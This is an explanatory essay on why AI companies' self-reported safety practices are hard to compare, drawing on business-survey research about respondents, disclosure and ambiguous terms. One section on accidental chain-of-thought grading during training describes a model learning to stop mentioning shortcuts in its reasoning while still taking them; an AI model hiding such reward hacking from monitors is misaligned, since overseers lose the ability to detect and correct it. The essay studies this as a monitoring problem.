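# Why self-reported AI safety practices are hard to compare across organisations

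## What AI companies report about safety and what a comparison assumes

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish accounts of how they test those systems, protect them against misuse and decide when to release them. Outsiders have few other sources, so they compare companies largely on these self-reports, and several research groups turn them into scores and rankings. Such a ranking is informative only if companies that give the same answer have roughly equivalent practices, which is often not the case.

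Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, receive a questionnaire with a box to tick for "external safety testing" of their newest model. Alder ticks it because a government institute examined the model for five weeks before release and took no money for the work. Birch ticks it because it paid a contractor to run a two-day check. Both answers are true, but the two companies look the same in the published results, and a reader can't tell from that row which model was tested more rigorously.

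### The documents behind a comparison

For questionnaires, an outside body writes the questions and company staff write the answers. The first international one, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, drew 25 reports in its first round in 2025. The OECD's own analysts were the first to read them. Replying is voluntary, and many companies decline. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on 100 points about their models and their business. Seven did so, half as many as the year before. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

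An AI company writes its own safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, including models it has not built yet. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California now requires large developers to publish one, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must supply one to the EU's AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists regulators, investors, firms that build products on the models, and civil society groups as readers.

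A system card is a document that a company issues with a new model to report which tests it ran, what risks it found and which safeguards it added. Some companies use the older term "model card", and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the two labels as largely interchangeable in practice. Publishing a card has become common, and Bengio and colleagues note that EU and Californian law now compels companies to share some information about risks. Researchers, customers and people who compile indexes use these cards, but companies follow no common template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed recent documentation from five leading developers and found major differences in scope and depth. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation, including tests by several outside organisations. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental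 footprint and how it behaves after further training.

Indexes are a step further removed from company practice, because their compilers work mainly from the other documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk, based its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on evidence about nine companies, collected under 37 headings. The evidence came partly from public material and partly from a survey that five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, each weighting the headings as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. It acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Four of the companies had published no safety framework, so their grades in that domain largely reflected the lack of one.

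No law requires an index, and a company cannot opt out of one by not responding. The institute graded the four companies that did not answer its survey, and Wan and colleagues compiled reports for six companies that had sent none. Indexes also reach far more people than the documents they are based on. When the institute published its latest edition, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the ranking to general readers, with Anthropic first, Meta up from sixth to fourth, and xAI down from fourth to seventh.

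### Constructs, indicators and two kinds of error

The quality of a company's safety practice is a construct, meaning something that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators. These indicators include a ticked box, a sentence in a framework, or a table of test results in a system card. Wan and colleagues call transparency "a nebulous concept" and measure it by splitting it into 100 indicators worth one point each.

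The same company can look different depending on what an index measures. Wan and colleagues measure openness. Stelling and colleagues measure companies' written commitments, which they note may not reflect actual practice. The Future of Life Institute tries to measure the practice itself, but it works mostly from what companies choose to publish and acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor implementation. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 from Wan and colleagues therefore reflects what IBM discloses, and does not show that IBM tests its models more thoroughly than Anthropic does.

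Statisticians distinguish two kinds of error in how an indicator measures a construct. Random error has no consistent direction, as when a respondent clicks the wrong line or a grader overlooks a paragraph. Systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction. A kitchen scale whose readings fluctuate has random error, and one set ten grams too high has systematic error. If a scale has both, averaging twenty weighings of the same flour reduces the random error, but the result is still about ten grams too high.

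Self-reports have an obvious source of systematic error. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which argues for fuller model cards, concedes that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. This bias distorts a ranking of companies only when it differs between them. If every company overstated its practice by ten points, the ranking would still be correct even though every score was wrong.

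### Five parts of a reported difference

There are several places where such a difference can arise, and it helps to separate them. Begin with the score that a perfectly informed grader would give to a company's actual practice. Then make the situation more realistic, one step at a time, and note how the score changes:

1. The company describes its practice itself. It knows everything and hides nothing, but it understands the words of the questions in its own way.
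2. The real respondent, who knows only part of what goes on in the company, takes over from the all-knowing one.
3. The company decides which of the respondent's answers to release, and in how much detail.
4. Real graders, with limited time and their own standards, score what the company released.

The score after the last step is the published one. Doing this for two companies and subtracting at each stage gives

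reported difference = difference in practice + difference in reading + difference in knowledge + difference in disclosure + difference in scoring.

In the opening example the reported difference is zero. Birch's generous reading of "external safety testing" has cancelled the whole of the real difference.

The best evidence on how well one respondent can know a whole company's practices comes from outside AI. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) surveyed American factories with the US Census Bureau and found that 40 per cent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. If practices vary similarly within AI companies, one answer for the whole company depends a good deal on which teams the respondent happens to know.

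Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft scores on an index of openness and invited a response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 of the 100 indicators, and final scores were 9.71 points higher than the drafts. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Most of the increase reflects greater openness, which the index is meant to measure. It probably doesn't reflect better safety practice, because a few weeks of emails and meetings with the scorers are unlikely to have changed how any company tested its models.

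Scoring is the easiest part to check, but scorers still disagree. Two members of the same team, working independently from the same evidence, disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, or roughly eleven per company, before settling them by discussion. They were judging fairly concrete indicators against written criteria, and graders who award a letter for a whole domain have much more room to differ.

In this invented example, differences in reporting can favour the company with weaker safety practice. Alder has the better practice, but its staff interpret the questions strictly and leave out every test the company paid for. The person who fills in the form doesn't know about some work in another department, and the lawyers then delete several details. Birch's staff interpret the questions generously, know their small organisation well and release nearly everything in a tidy format that graders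 like.

| | Alder | Birch | Alder minus Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, scored by a fully informed grader | 70 | 55 | +15 |
| Reading of the questions | −4 | +6 | −10 |
| Respondent's knowledge | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Disclosure | −8 | −2 | −6 |
| Scoring | −1 | +3 | −4 |
| **Reported score** | **52** | **61** | **−9** |

Alder is 15 points ahead in practice but 9 points behind in the published table. No single distortion is as large as the real gap, but all four lower Alder's relative score, and together they reverse the order. This may not be a coincidence, because the caution that leads a company to test more may also lead it to read questions narrowly and let its lawyers cut more.

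The split is bookkeeping, not a statistical model. The parts add up because each is defined as whatever changes at its step. The split does not assume that the errors are independent or average zero, and taking the steps in another order would change their sizes. A reader cannot recover the five parts from the published table, because it gives only their sum, −9, and countless combinations of five numbers add up to that. The split does show that treating the nine points as a difference in safety practice means assuming that the other four parts are zero or cancel out.

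### Why errors do not average out over nine companies

Survey researchers still learn a great deal about businesses despite all of these errors, largely because their samples are large. Bloom and colleagues worked with two waves of 35,000 plants. Suppose each plant's score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The typical error of an average over *n* scores is then 10/√*n*, which is about 0.05 points for 35,000 plants and 3.3 points for nine companies.

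The disadvantage of small numbers is greater than these figures suggest, because few readers of an AI index want to know the average of the nine companies. They want to know whether one named company is ahead of another, and that comparison involves no averaging over companies. Each score keeps its full error of 10 points, and the difference between two scores has a typical error of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. Economists who study factories rarely have this problem, because they compare thousands of plants with thousands of others and are not interested in whether one particular plant outperforms another.

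Large samples also reduce the effect of some errors that are systematic within a single firm. For example, firms differ in how strictly they read questions and in whether cautious lawyers review their answers. Across thousands of firms, such differences largely offset each other, much like random error, provided they are unrelated to what the researcher is studying. A bias that all firms share, such as a general wish to look good, remains in a sample of any size. When only nine companies are compared, each company's habits move it up or down the table.

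Grouping the companies does not help much either. With the same assumed error of 10 points, the average of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would still be uncertain by almost 6 points. The institute's observation that Europe leads in regulation while its top company came last in safety is based only on Mistral, the one European company in the index.

Using many indicators and several graders reduces random error in the scores, but it does little to correct for a strict legal department that reviews all of a company's answers and shifts them in the same direction.

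Some of the published margins are small enough for this to matter. In the 2026 index, Z.ai placed fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87, on a scale that runs to 4.3. Neighbouring letter grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. If five experts graded a domain and one of them moved a company's grade by a single step, that company's overall score would change by 0.3/(5 × 6) = 0.01, the entire gap between the two companies. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C on the scorecard when its score fell from 2.31, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to 2.28. In that earlier edition, only 0.07 points separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth.

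It would take very large errors to reverse the order of Anthropic, at 2.66, and Mistral, at 0.33. But some of the gap reflects disclosure, because Anthropic answered the institute's survey and Mistral did not, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

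## How an organisation arrives at an answer

A company's answer to a questionnaire depends on what the people who write it know, how they read the question and what their managers let them send. Survey researchers use the term "response process" for all the steps that produce an answer. Their findings from ordinary businesses explain how two companies' answers can differ even when nobody at either company means to mislead.

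### From four steps to eight

Most accounts start from a model of how individuals answer survey questions, published by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau in 1984. Suppose an interviewer asks someone how often they saw a doctor last year. The person works out whether a dentist counts (comprehension), recalls the visits (retrieval), decides whether a half-remembered appointment fell within the year (judgement) and gives a number, perhaps after adjusting it slightly (response).

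A business respondent describes an organisation instead of a life, and memory rarely suffices. Edwards and Cantor adapted the model in 1991 by adding the making of records at the start and, later on, a choice between memory and records as the source of the answer. Willimack and Nichols (2010), in *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*, added steps that belong to the organisation. They drew on visits to 30 large American companies, where the staff who complete government surveys talked with Census Bureau researchers, typically for at least three hours. Their model has eight steps:

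1. People in the business create records and memories of what it does.
2. The business chooses one or more respondents.
3. The business decides how much priority the request deserves.
4. The respondent interprets the question.
5. The respondent retrieves information from memory, records or colleagues.
6. The respondent judges whether this information answers the question.
7. The respondent fits the answer to the form.
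8. The business releases it.

Steps 4 to 7 come from Tourangeau. Willimack and Nichols argue that the three earlier steps set the context for the respondent's thinking and can add errors, and that release may also add errors. They chose the 30 companies by judgement and warn against drawing statistical conclusions, so the model can suggest where errors can arise but not how common they are.

Businesses also answer many surveys repeatedly. In *The multidimensional integral business survey response model*, Bavdaž (2010) proposed a model that can cover the response process over several rounds of a survey, in which last year's answer becomes one of the records used to produce this year's.

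### One question, two companies

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, receive the question "Do you log all internal use of your models?" The form has boxes for yes and no and a space for comments.

The companies' logging practices differed long before they received the form. Alder's staff reach its models through a gateway that stores the full text of every exchange for ninety days so that the security team can investigate leaks. Alder's researchers can also run unreleased models directly on the computing cluster, which records only who ran a job and for how long. Everyone at Birch uses a single gateway, which stores names, times and the amount of text, but not the text itself, because the finance department only wants to charge each team for its use.

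Neither company designed its records to answer this question, which is normal. Willimack and Nichols found that companies mainly record what they need for management, regulators and accounting standards. The economic census asked for the county where each establishment was located, but many respondents said their records did not include it. Communications, finance and transport companies did not assign revenue to individual sites, because managers had no use for those figures.

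Alder gives the form to a policy manager who has been in the job for eight months, and Birch gives it to the engineer who built the gateway. At the companies Willimack and Nichols visited, the task of answering the survey often went to someone who had experience with it, but sometimes to a new employee as training. Many of the people they met had held their positions for two years or less, and they rarely found the same person answering two consecutive economic censuses, which are five years apart. An AI company's answer could likewise change from one edition of an index to the next because a different person wrote it.

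Alder's policy manager has a legally required report due the same week, so she spends one afternoon on this voluntary form. Birch's engineer has a full day to complete it because a customer has asked to see the published results.

They also read the question differently, though both readings are reasonable. Alder's manager takes "log" to mean keeping the text of an exchange, and counts researchers' automated runs as "internal use". Birch's engineer counts any record of use as a log, and takes "internal use" to mean employees typing into the company's assistant.

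The engineer can answer from memory, but the manager has to write to two teams. She asks the cluster team "Do you keep prompts?" without forwarding the original question, and the team says no. *Sources of Measurement Errors in Business Surveys* (Bavdaž, 2010) describes the same habit among 28 Slovenian businesses completing a quarterly trade survey. At one large business, a head in the sales department sent a copy of the form to the accounting department, where two people shared it. The head got the employment figures from a third colleague by phone and had her supervisor sign the form as a formality. Elsewhere, some coordinators passed on the questionnaire with its instructions and others sent a single page. Some told colleagues only how they themselves understood the questions, so those colleagues couldn't notice if the coordinator had misread one.

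Alder's manager now knows that the cluster keeps no text, and she decides that the word "all" rules out a yes. She ticks no and explains in the comment space that the gateway stores everything and the cluster does not. Alder's lawyers delete her comment because it would show an intruder where to work unobserved. Birch's engineer remembers an outage in March that wiped out two days of records, but he thinks answering no because of it would be pedantic. He ticks yes, and Birch's founder approves the form within a minute.

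The published table lists "no" for Alder and "yes" for Birch. But after a leak, investigators at Alder could read nearly everything staff had typed into the gateway in the previous three months, while investigators at Birch could read none of it.

The answers differed mainly because the two respondents interpreted the word "log" differently. Both would have answered no if they had taken it to mean keeping the text, and both would have answered yes if they had accepted any record of use, since even Alder's cluster records who ran each job. A reader could still have worked out the difference from the manager's comment, but the lawyers removed it at the last step.

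### Reading a form through one's own records

Respondents tend to read a question in the terms that their own records already use. This happened with the BE-605, a quarterly form on which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis collects figures about payments and debts between American companies and their foreign owners. The bureau sends it to about 4,000 companies in which a foreign owner holds at least 10 per cent. Some of them found it so confusing that the bureau asked survey specialists at the Census Bureau for help. *From Start to Pilot* (Tuttle, Morrison and Willimack, 2010) describes what the specialists learned from interviewing respondents at 28 companies about forms they had recently completed.

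US accounting rules normally require a company to consolidate, or combine the figures of all the businesses it controls, at home and abroad. The BE-605 rules require companies to leave out the foreign businesses. In several cases, respondents had included them, as they would in an ordinary financial report. If a company with $600 million of assets at home and $400 million in foreign subsidiaries made this mistake, it would report $1 billion.

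An insurance company made the opposite error, leaving out a subsidiary with $2 billion in assets, because its respondent followed its regulators' reporting rules, which matched neither the accounting rules nor the survey's. Several respondents at large multinationals also misread "foreign parent". They named the company at the top of the ownership chain, because it makes the decisions, while the bureau meant the foreign company that directly owned the American one.

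The bureau had defined its terms in small print in separate instructions, which respondents tended to ignore. One man explained in detail the figures he had entered in a section on "foreign affiliates of the foreign parent" before he read the question, apparently for the first time, and asked what such an affiliate was.

The specialists moved the instructions next to the questions and turned the most important rules into yes-or-no questions. They tested drafts in cognitive interviews, in which respondents work through a form while a researcher watches and asks follow-up questions. The bureau then sent the new form to 657 companies, and about 350 returned it within eight weeks. Nearly all the respondents the specialists interviewed afterwards had worked from the previous quarter's report, carrying each item over to its new place. That routine saves time, but it can preserve an old misreading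 for years. A few people with long experience of the survey found instructions they had never noticed.

Most respondents liked having the instructions near the questions. Tuttle and colleagues expect the new form to reduce errors, but their attempt to compare how often the old and new forms failed the bureau's automatic checks was inconclusive.

Even professional survey writers misread surveys. For *Development and Testing of Business Survey Questionnaires*, Moore, Bavdaž and colleagues asked national statistical institutes how they test their own forms. In this kind of research, "coding" means sorting interview material into themes, but some institutes answered as if it meant the codes of standard classifications. The researchers excluded several institutes because their answers suggested such misunderstandings or had too many gaps.

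AI companies are probably harder to survey than the companies that receive the BE-605. American accountants follow shared rules, so the bureau's analysts can guess which mistakes to look for, and they telephone companies whose figures look suspicious. A wrong "yes" from an AI company is much harder to notice than a missing $2 billion. AI companies also have no comparable rules for defining terms like "internal use", and each builds its records around its own systems. They are therefore likely to misread questions in different ways, which can change how they rank against each other.

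### Two respondents in one organisation

Researchers can measure how much an answer depends on the respondent by asking two people about the same organisation. In the American factory survey by Bloom and colleagues, two people at each of about 500 plants each completed the 2010 questionnaire. Each person's answers to questions on topics such as production targets and promotions gave the plant a management score. Bloom and colleagues estimated from the differences between the paired scores that measurement error accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in scores.

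The usual statistic for this kind of agreement is the intraclass correlation. If the errors of the two respondents are unrelated, it equals

agreement = variance between organisations / (variance between organisations + variance due to respondents).

Error accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in single-respondent scores and depends on who filled in the form and how. The other 55 per cent reflects differences between plants, so the agreement between the two people is 0.55. This is not the share of questions they answered the same way.

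A score from one respondent per plant is good enough for studying thousands of plants but poor for comparing two. If true scores and errors both follow a bell curve, ranking two randomly chosen plants on one respondent's form each will give the wrong order about 23 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores of two independent respondents per plant would raise reliability to 0.71 and cut wrong orderings to about 18 per cent.

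*Measurement Error in Research on Human Resources and Firm Performance* (Gerhart et al., 2000) compared several people's answers about personnel practices within the same companies and found that they agreed poorly. This cast doubt on the many studies that had relied on one informant per firm.

These figures do not transfer directly to AI companies. A factory manager can walk around a single site, whereas the work that a safety questionnaire covers may be spread over dozens of teams. That should make agreement worse, but an AI company can also choose a well-informed respondent and have colleagues check the draft, which should improve it.

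The statistic also depends on how much the organisations differ. Suppose the variance between plants is 55 and the variance due to respondents is 45, which gives the 0.55 above. If a group of companies had more similar practices, with a variance of 15 between them, the same respondent variance would give an agreement of 15/(15 + 45) = 0.25. A questionnaire that distinguishes good factories from bad ones reasonably well could therefore fail to distinguish between a few leading AI companies with similar practices.

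For tick-box questions, researchers sometimes report the percentage of pairs of respondents who gave the same answer, which can be high by chance alone. If 90 per cent of respondents tick yes whatever their company does, two of them will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

High agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, either. Two engineers at Birch would both say that the company logs all internal use, because they understand the word the same way and look at the same gateway. The formula would count their shared misreading as a real feature of Birch.

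### When the company itself does not know

A careful respondent with access to every colleague can still give a wrong answer if nobody in the company knows the right one. Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic show how this can happen.

Both concern the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earns high scores more likely. If the scores also depend on the CoT, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and developers can then learn less from reading it.

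In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, while training some recent models, it had accidentally let some of the models that graded their attempts see their reasoning. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts. OpenAI found the error only after it had built a system to detect such training automatically and used it to scan past runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read a draft of the disclosure and published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

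If a questionnaire had asked OpenAI before that scan whether it kept reasoning hidden from graders, its staff would presumably have said yes in good faith. The evidence to the contrary was in past training runs, but OpenAI had not yet searched them for it, so a clearer question or a better-connected respondent would not have helped.

Anthropic had already reported the same kind of mistake. Its graders had seen the reasoning in 8 per cent of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised the company for this and applauded OpenAI for "seemingly" doing better. Anyone who ranked the two companies on this practice then would have put OpenAI ahead, largely because OpenAI had not yet discovered its own error.

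The figures of 1.5 and 8 per cent are also a poor basis for ranking the companies, because they may be shares of different things. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI's post left it unclear how much of the model's reinforcement learning was affected.

OpenAI then checked whether the mistake had done harm. It found no easily measurable effect on the grades, and a score for how well people or software can monitor the model through its reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, saying that this evidence removed 80 per cent of the additional concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. But a very weak effect can build up over a very long training run, and OpenAI's staff knew how much training it had done but did not publish the figure because it is commercially sensitive. The obstacle here was release, the last step of the response process, whereas before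 the scan it had been a lack of knowledge.

A mistake of this kind could also spoil the evidence staff would use to answer a question. Suppose a company means to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but accidentally also penalises reasoning that mentions them. The model may then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

To answer a questionnaire about whether this company's training reduced shortcuts, an employee might count how often they appeared in the model's reasoning. The employee would see a drop and report a success. The count would be accurate, but after the penalty it would no longer be a good measure of how often the model took shortcuts.

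OpenAI learned of its mistake because it checked, and a company that checks more thoroughly will tend to have more mistakes to report. Asked "Do you know of any case in which you trained on a model's reasoning by accident?", a company that scans every run and finds nothing can truthfully answer no, and so can a company that has never checked. To tell them apart, whoever writes the questionnaire would also have to ask whether and how each company checked.

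## How much the reading of a word changes the answer

Alder's and Birch's answers about logging differed because two people understood one word differently. Survey researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly with words much plainer than those in AI safety questionnaires.

The British researcher William Belson asked people who had recently answered survey questions how they had understood each one. In *The Design and Understanding of Survey Questions* (1981), he reported that on average only 29 per cent had understood a question within the limits he set around its intended meaning. Belson chose questions with features likely to cause misunderstanding, so the figure should be higher for a typical questionnaire.

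Misreadings can also cancel out across a large sample. Floyd Fowler tested this in 1992 by rewriting seven questions from national health surveys to clarify poorly defined terms. The new wording produced significantly different estimates, so the unclear terms had caused systematic error.

### Cigarettes and floor lamps

The psychologists Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad asked a group of New Yorkers a question from a US government survey on tobacco, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Some people counted cigars, pipes or marijuana. Others left out cigarettes they had only puffed on or had not bought themselves.

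After the interview, the respondents filled in a multiple-choice form about how they had understood the words. They then answered the survey again with the official definitions beside the questions. Conrad and Schober report the results for 125 people in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (2005). In 59 per cent of cases, a respondent's understanding differed from the official one in at least one respect. In 45 per cent of those cases, or roughly 27 per cent of all cases (0.59 × 0.45), the answer changed the second time. On the question about 100 cigarettes, differences in understanding put 10 per cent of respondents in the wrong group, smoker or non-smoker.

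Some of those answers might have changed anyway, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) describes an experiment that allowed for this. Interviewers asked 227 people from a national sample ten questions about housing and purchases, and different interviewers repeated the questions a week later. In the first round, the interviewers left the meaning of the questions entirely to the respondents. Half of the second-round interviews followed the same rule. In the other half, interviewers could explain what a term officially covered, either on request or when they thought the respondent needed help.

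Without explanations, 11 per cent of answers changed between the two rounds. With explanations, 22 per cent changed, and the purchases people now listed fitted the official definitions much better. The 11-point difference is a rough estimate of how often people misread ordinary factual questions badly enough to answer them wrongly. If two AI companies made such errors at the same rate, and independently of each other, at least one of them would answer wrongly on about 21 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.89 × 0.89).

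The true rate for AI companies could well be higher. A misreading doesn't change the answer when the respondent's situation is clear-cut. Someone who has not moved house will correctly report no moving expenses, whatever they think the phrase includes. Similarly, a company that gives no outsider access to its models will correctly answer no to a question about external safety testing. Misreadings matter in borderline cases like Birch's two-day check by a paid contractor, which only some definitions would include. Such cases are probably common, because companies are still inventing many of their safety practices.

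Schober and Conrad studied borderline cases in the laboratory in 1997. They gave respondents fictional documents, such as a shop receipt, and had interviewers ask questions about them by telephone. If the receipt was for an end table, the question whether the household had bought furniture was easy. If it was for a floor lamp, the right answer depended on the survey's definition of furniture. In 2004, with Scott Fricker, they compared five sets of rules for interviewers. The figures are for the ambiguous cases:

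| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Read out the question and nothing else | 28% |
| Explain in their own words, if asked | 55% |
| Read out the official definition, if asked | 59% |
| Read out the official definition, asked or not | 66% |
| Explain in their own words, asked or not | 87% |

An accuracy of 28 per cent on a yes-or-no question is worse than chance, so most respondents evidently shared an everyday reading that contradicted the official definition. Respondents asked for help in only 47 per cent of the ambiguous cases and interviewers had to notice the rest themselves, which is partly why the interviewers with the most freedom did best.

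Interviews take longer when interviewers can explain terms. The 1997 laboratory interviews lasted about three times as long, though half of the questions were ambiguous by design, and those in the national telephone survey lasted 80 per cent longer. The extra time matters to an agency that interviews thousands of households, but it would hardly matter to an index of nine companies. The index's compilers would, however, have to agree beforehand on what each term covers so that interviewers could explain it.

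Many survey researchers worry that if interviewers improvise, answers will vary with the interviewer. In the 2004 experiment, interviewers who used their own words gave accurate explanations 93 per cent of the time. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, tested this in a national face-to-face survey. Explanations improved the answers there too, and did not make them depend substantially more on who asked the questions. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, report that explanations also improve answers to opinion questions, which is relevant to safety questionnaires that ask staff to judge whether a safeguard is adequate.

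### What firms call innovation

Statisticians have asked firms about innovation for decades, and about 100 countries have run surveys based on the same guidelines, the OECD's *Oslo Manual*. The 2005 edition defines an innovation as a new or significantly improved product or process, or a new method of marketing or organisation. It must be new to the firm, though not necessarily to the world, and the firm must have put it into use, but it does not have to succeed.

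To learn whether managers use the word "innovation" this way, the OECD organised cognitive interviews in several countries. *NESTI Cognitive Interviews Protocols for Round One Scoping Interviews* (van Cruysen, 2012) set out the first round, which covered how firms view and manage innovation. The U.S. Census Bureau (2019) described interviews with American companies, whose staff explained how they used the word before they saw the official definition. Many said an innovation had to be fully commercialised. A firm that takes this view would not report a better way of running its own warehouse, which the manual counts as an innovation.

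In 2016, Fernando Galindo-Rueda and Adriana Van Cruysen reported the OECD's finding that American respondents tended to reserve "innovation" for something new or unique, while Europeans were more inclined to include improvements. Suppose an American and a European manufacturer both make the same significant improvement to an existing pump. Both have innovated by the manual's definition, but the American may well report no innovation while the European reports one. A gap between reported American and European innovation rates could therefore come partly from how respondents understand the word.

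A firm's size may have a similar effect. In Poland, the smallest firms reported more innovation than somewhat larger ones, possibly because they are more willing to call an improvement an innovation.

In World Bank surveys in developing countries, firms that reported a new product or process had to describe it. Analysts then read the descriptions, reclassified some cases and rejected others. *The Nature of Innovation in Developing Countries*, a chapter in a 2017 World Bank book, reports that some firms had listed discounts, new packaging or a new group of customers as product or process innovations. Firms in poor countries sometimes counted new light fittings as a process innovation. Innovation rates fell after this check, most of all in Africa and eastern Europe, and especially for products.

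The size of the drop varied too much between countries for a single failure rate to be very meaningful. In a smaller study in Chile, Aroca and Stough examined a random sample of 50 small and medium-sized firms that had reported considerable innovation. Only one in five had produced truly innovative results and grown in the process, which gives a failure rate of four in five. But this test was stricter than the *Oslo Manual*, which does not require growth, so the failure rate is higher than the share of firms that had misread the question.

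Overclaiming varied between countries, which matters more for a ranking. Firms in some very poor countries reported more innovation than firms in China, Colombia or South Africa. When the World Bank's analysts counted only products that were new to the whole country or the world, the share of innovating firms instead rose with national income, from roughly 3 to 10 per cent. The narrower category leaves firms less room for interpretation, but it also measures something different. An importer in South Sudan that starts selling a foreign product may be right to call it new to the firm.

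These answers also vary for reasons other than how people read a word. *Measuring firm-level innovation using short questionnaires*, by Cirera and Muzi, reports an experiment in 15 countries in which interviewers asked the same firm the same question twice, some weeks apart and often with the same person answering. They asked it once in a short set of questions within a general business survey and once in a long questionnaire about innovation. In some countries, the two answers differed in more than 30 per cent of cases on average. Discrepancies were more common when the interviews were further apart and when the interviewing was poorer. Neither the respondent's experience nor cards explaining the terms seemed to make a difference. Cirera and Muzi concluded that the framing of the questions had more to do with the errors than misunderstanding did.

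### Audits, assessments and autonomy

There is less research on AI terms. The largest study so far is *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024), which the UK government commissioned from DG Cities, a British consultancy, to find out how businesses talk about "AI assurance". This is the government's name for checking that AI systems work and that people use them as intended. The study draws on an online survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and on interviews with 30 more.

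In the survey, 38 per cent of respondents preferred "responsible AI" as the label for AI that works and is used as intended, 28 per cent preferred "trustworthy AI" and 20 per cent preferred "ethical AI". Support for "ethical AI" was higher in medicine and health sciences, at 38 per cent. Some people in finance liked "responsible" because their industry had moved towards "responsible banking" after the 2008 crash. Those in recruitment and personnel tended to connect "trustworthy" with transparency, and several also linked trust to equality and diversity.

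These percentages show which words people prefer, but people with different preferences may still mean the same thing. Houghton and King note that businesses often used "responsible" and "trustworthy" interchangeably. Another question gives better evidence about meaning. Half of the respondents said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" meant different things. They described an audit as a formal check, usually by an outsider, whereas a firm could do its own testing and assessment. A company whose own staff check every model would therefore answer no to "Do you audit your models?" if it used this definition, but yes if it used a looser one.

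Of the managers, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessment as a way to check AI, but only 35 per cent were familiar with red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The familiar term may be the riskier one to put in a questionnaire, because someone who has never heard of red teaming knows that they need an explanation, while few managers would look up "risk assessment". *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors* describes this problem in survey questions about disability and residence, where respondents believe they know what a term means and apply a definition that differs from the survey's. Staff at AI companies know what red teaming is, but they also have settled habits about which of their own activities they call red teaming.

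Researchers can test how much guidance people need to apply such terms consistently. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed an experiment in which people read short descriptions of AI systems and classified them. In one version, participants chose among four levels of autonomy and three levels of impact. All of them first read definitions of the levels, but only half worked with a rubric, a grid that described each of the 12 combinations. Any difference between the two halves would show what the rubric adds for people who have already read the definitions.

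CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* also contains two later versions of the questionnaire, which define the levels of autonomy identically but label them differently. One calls them "significant", "some" and "minimal". The other calls them "action" (the system acts by itself), "decision" (it recommends something to a human) and "perception" (it only flags information). People can more easily agree on whether a system acts by itself than on whether its autonomy is "significant". A safety questionnaire could similarly ask how many days a test lasted instead of whether it was thorough. CSET's grid still leaves room for disagreement about impact, because a user has to decide which risks are "serious" and which are "mitigable".

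### Why printing a definition is not enough

Defining every important term on the form helps only if respondents read the definitions, and many do not. Conrad and Schober offered definitions in a laboratory version of a web survey, where respondents could click on a term to see what it meant. Respondents clicked in 83 per cent of the ambiguous cases when they were told to use the definitions to be sure of understanding the questions, but in 23 per cent when they were merely told that definitions were available.

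People are more likely to check a definition when they need the answer themselves. In another experiment, participants had to decide, for example, whether a den that someone slept in was a bedroom. Some were answering a survey question about the number of bedrooms, and others were looking up the rent for a home of that size. Across all the ambiguous cases, those looking up a rent clicked for the definition 48 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those answering a survey. Conrad and Schober point out that a respondent who misreads a survey question suffers no consequences.

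Having something at stake may not make an AI company read a term more carefully. If a generous reading of "external testing" earns a better score, its staff have little reason to look for a strict one.

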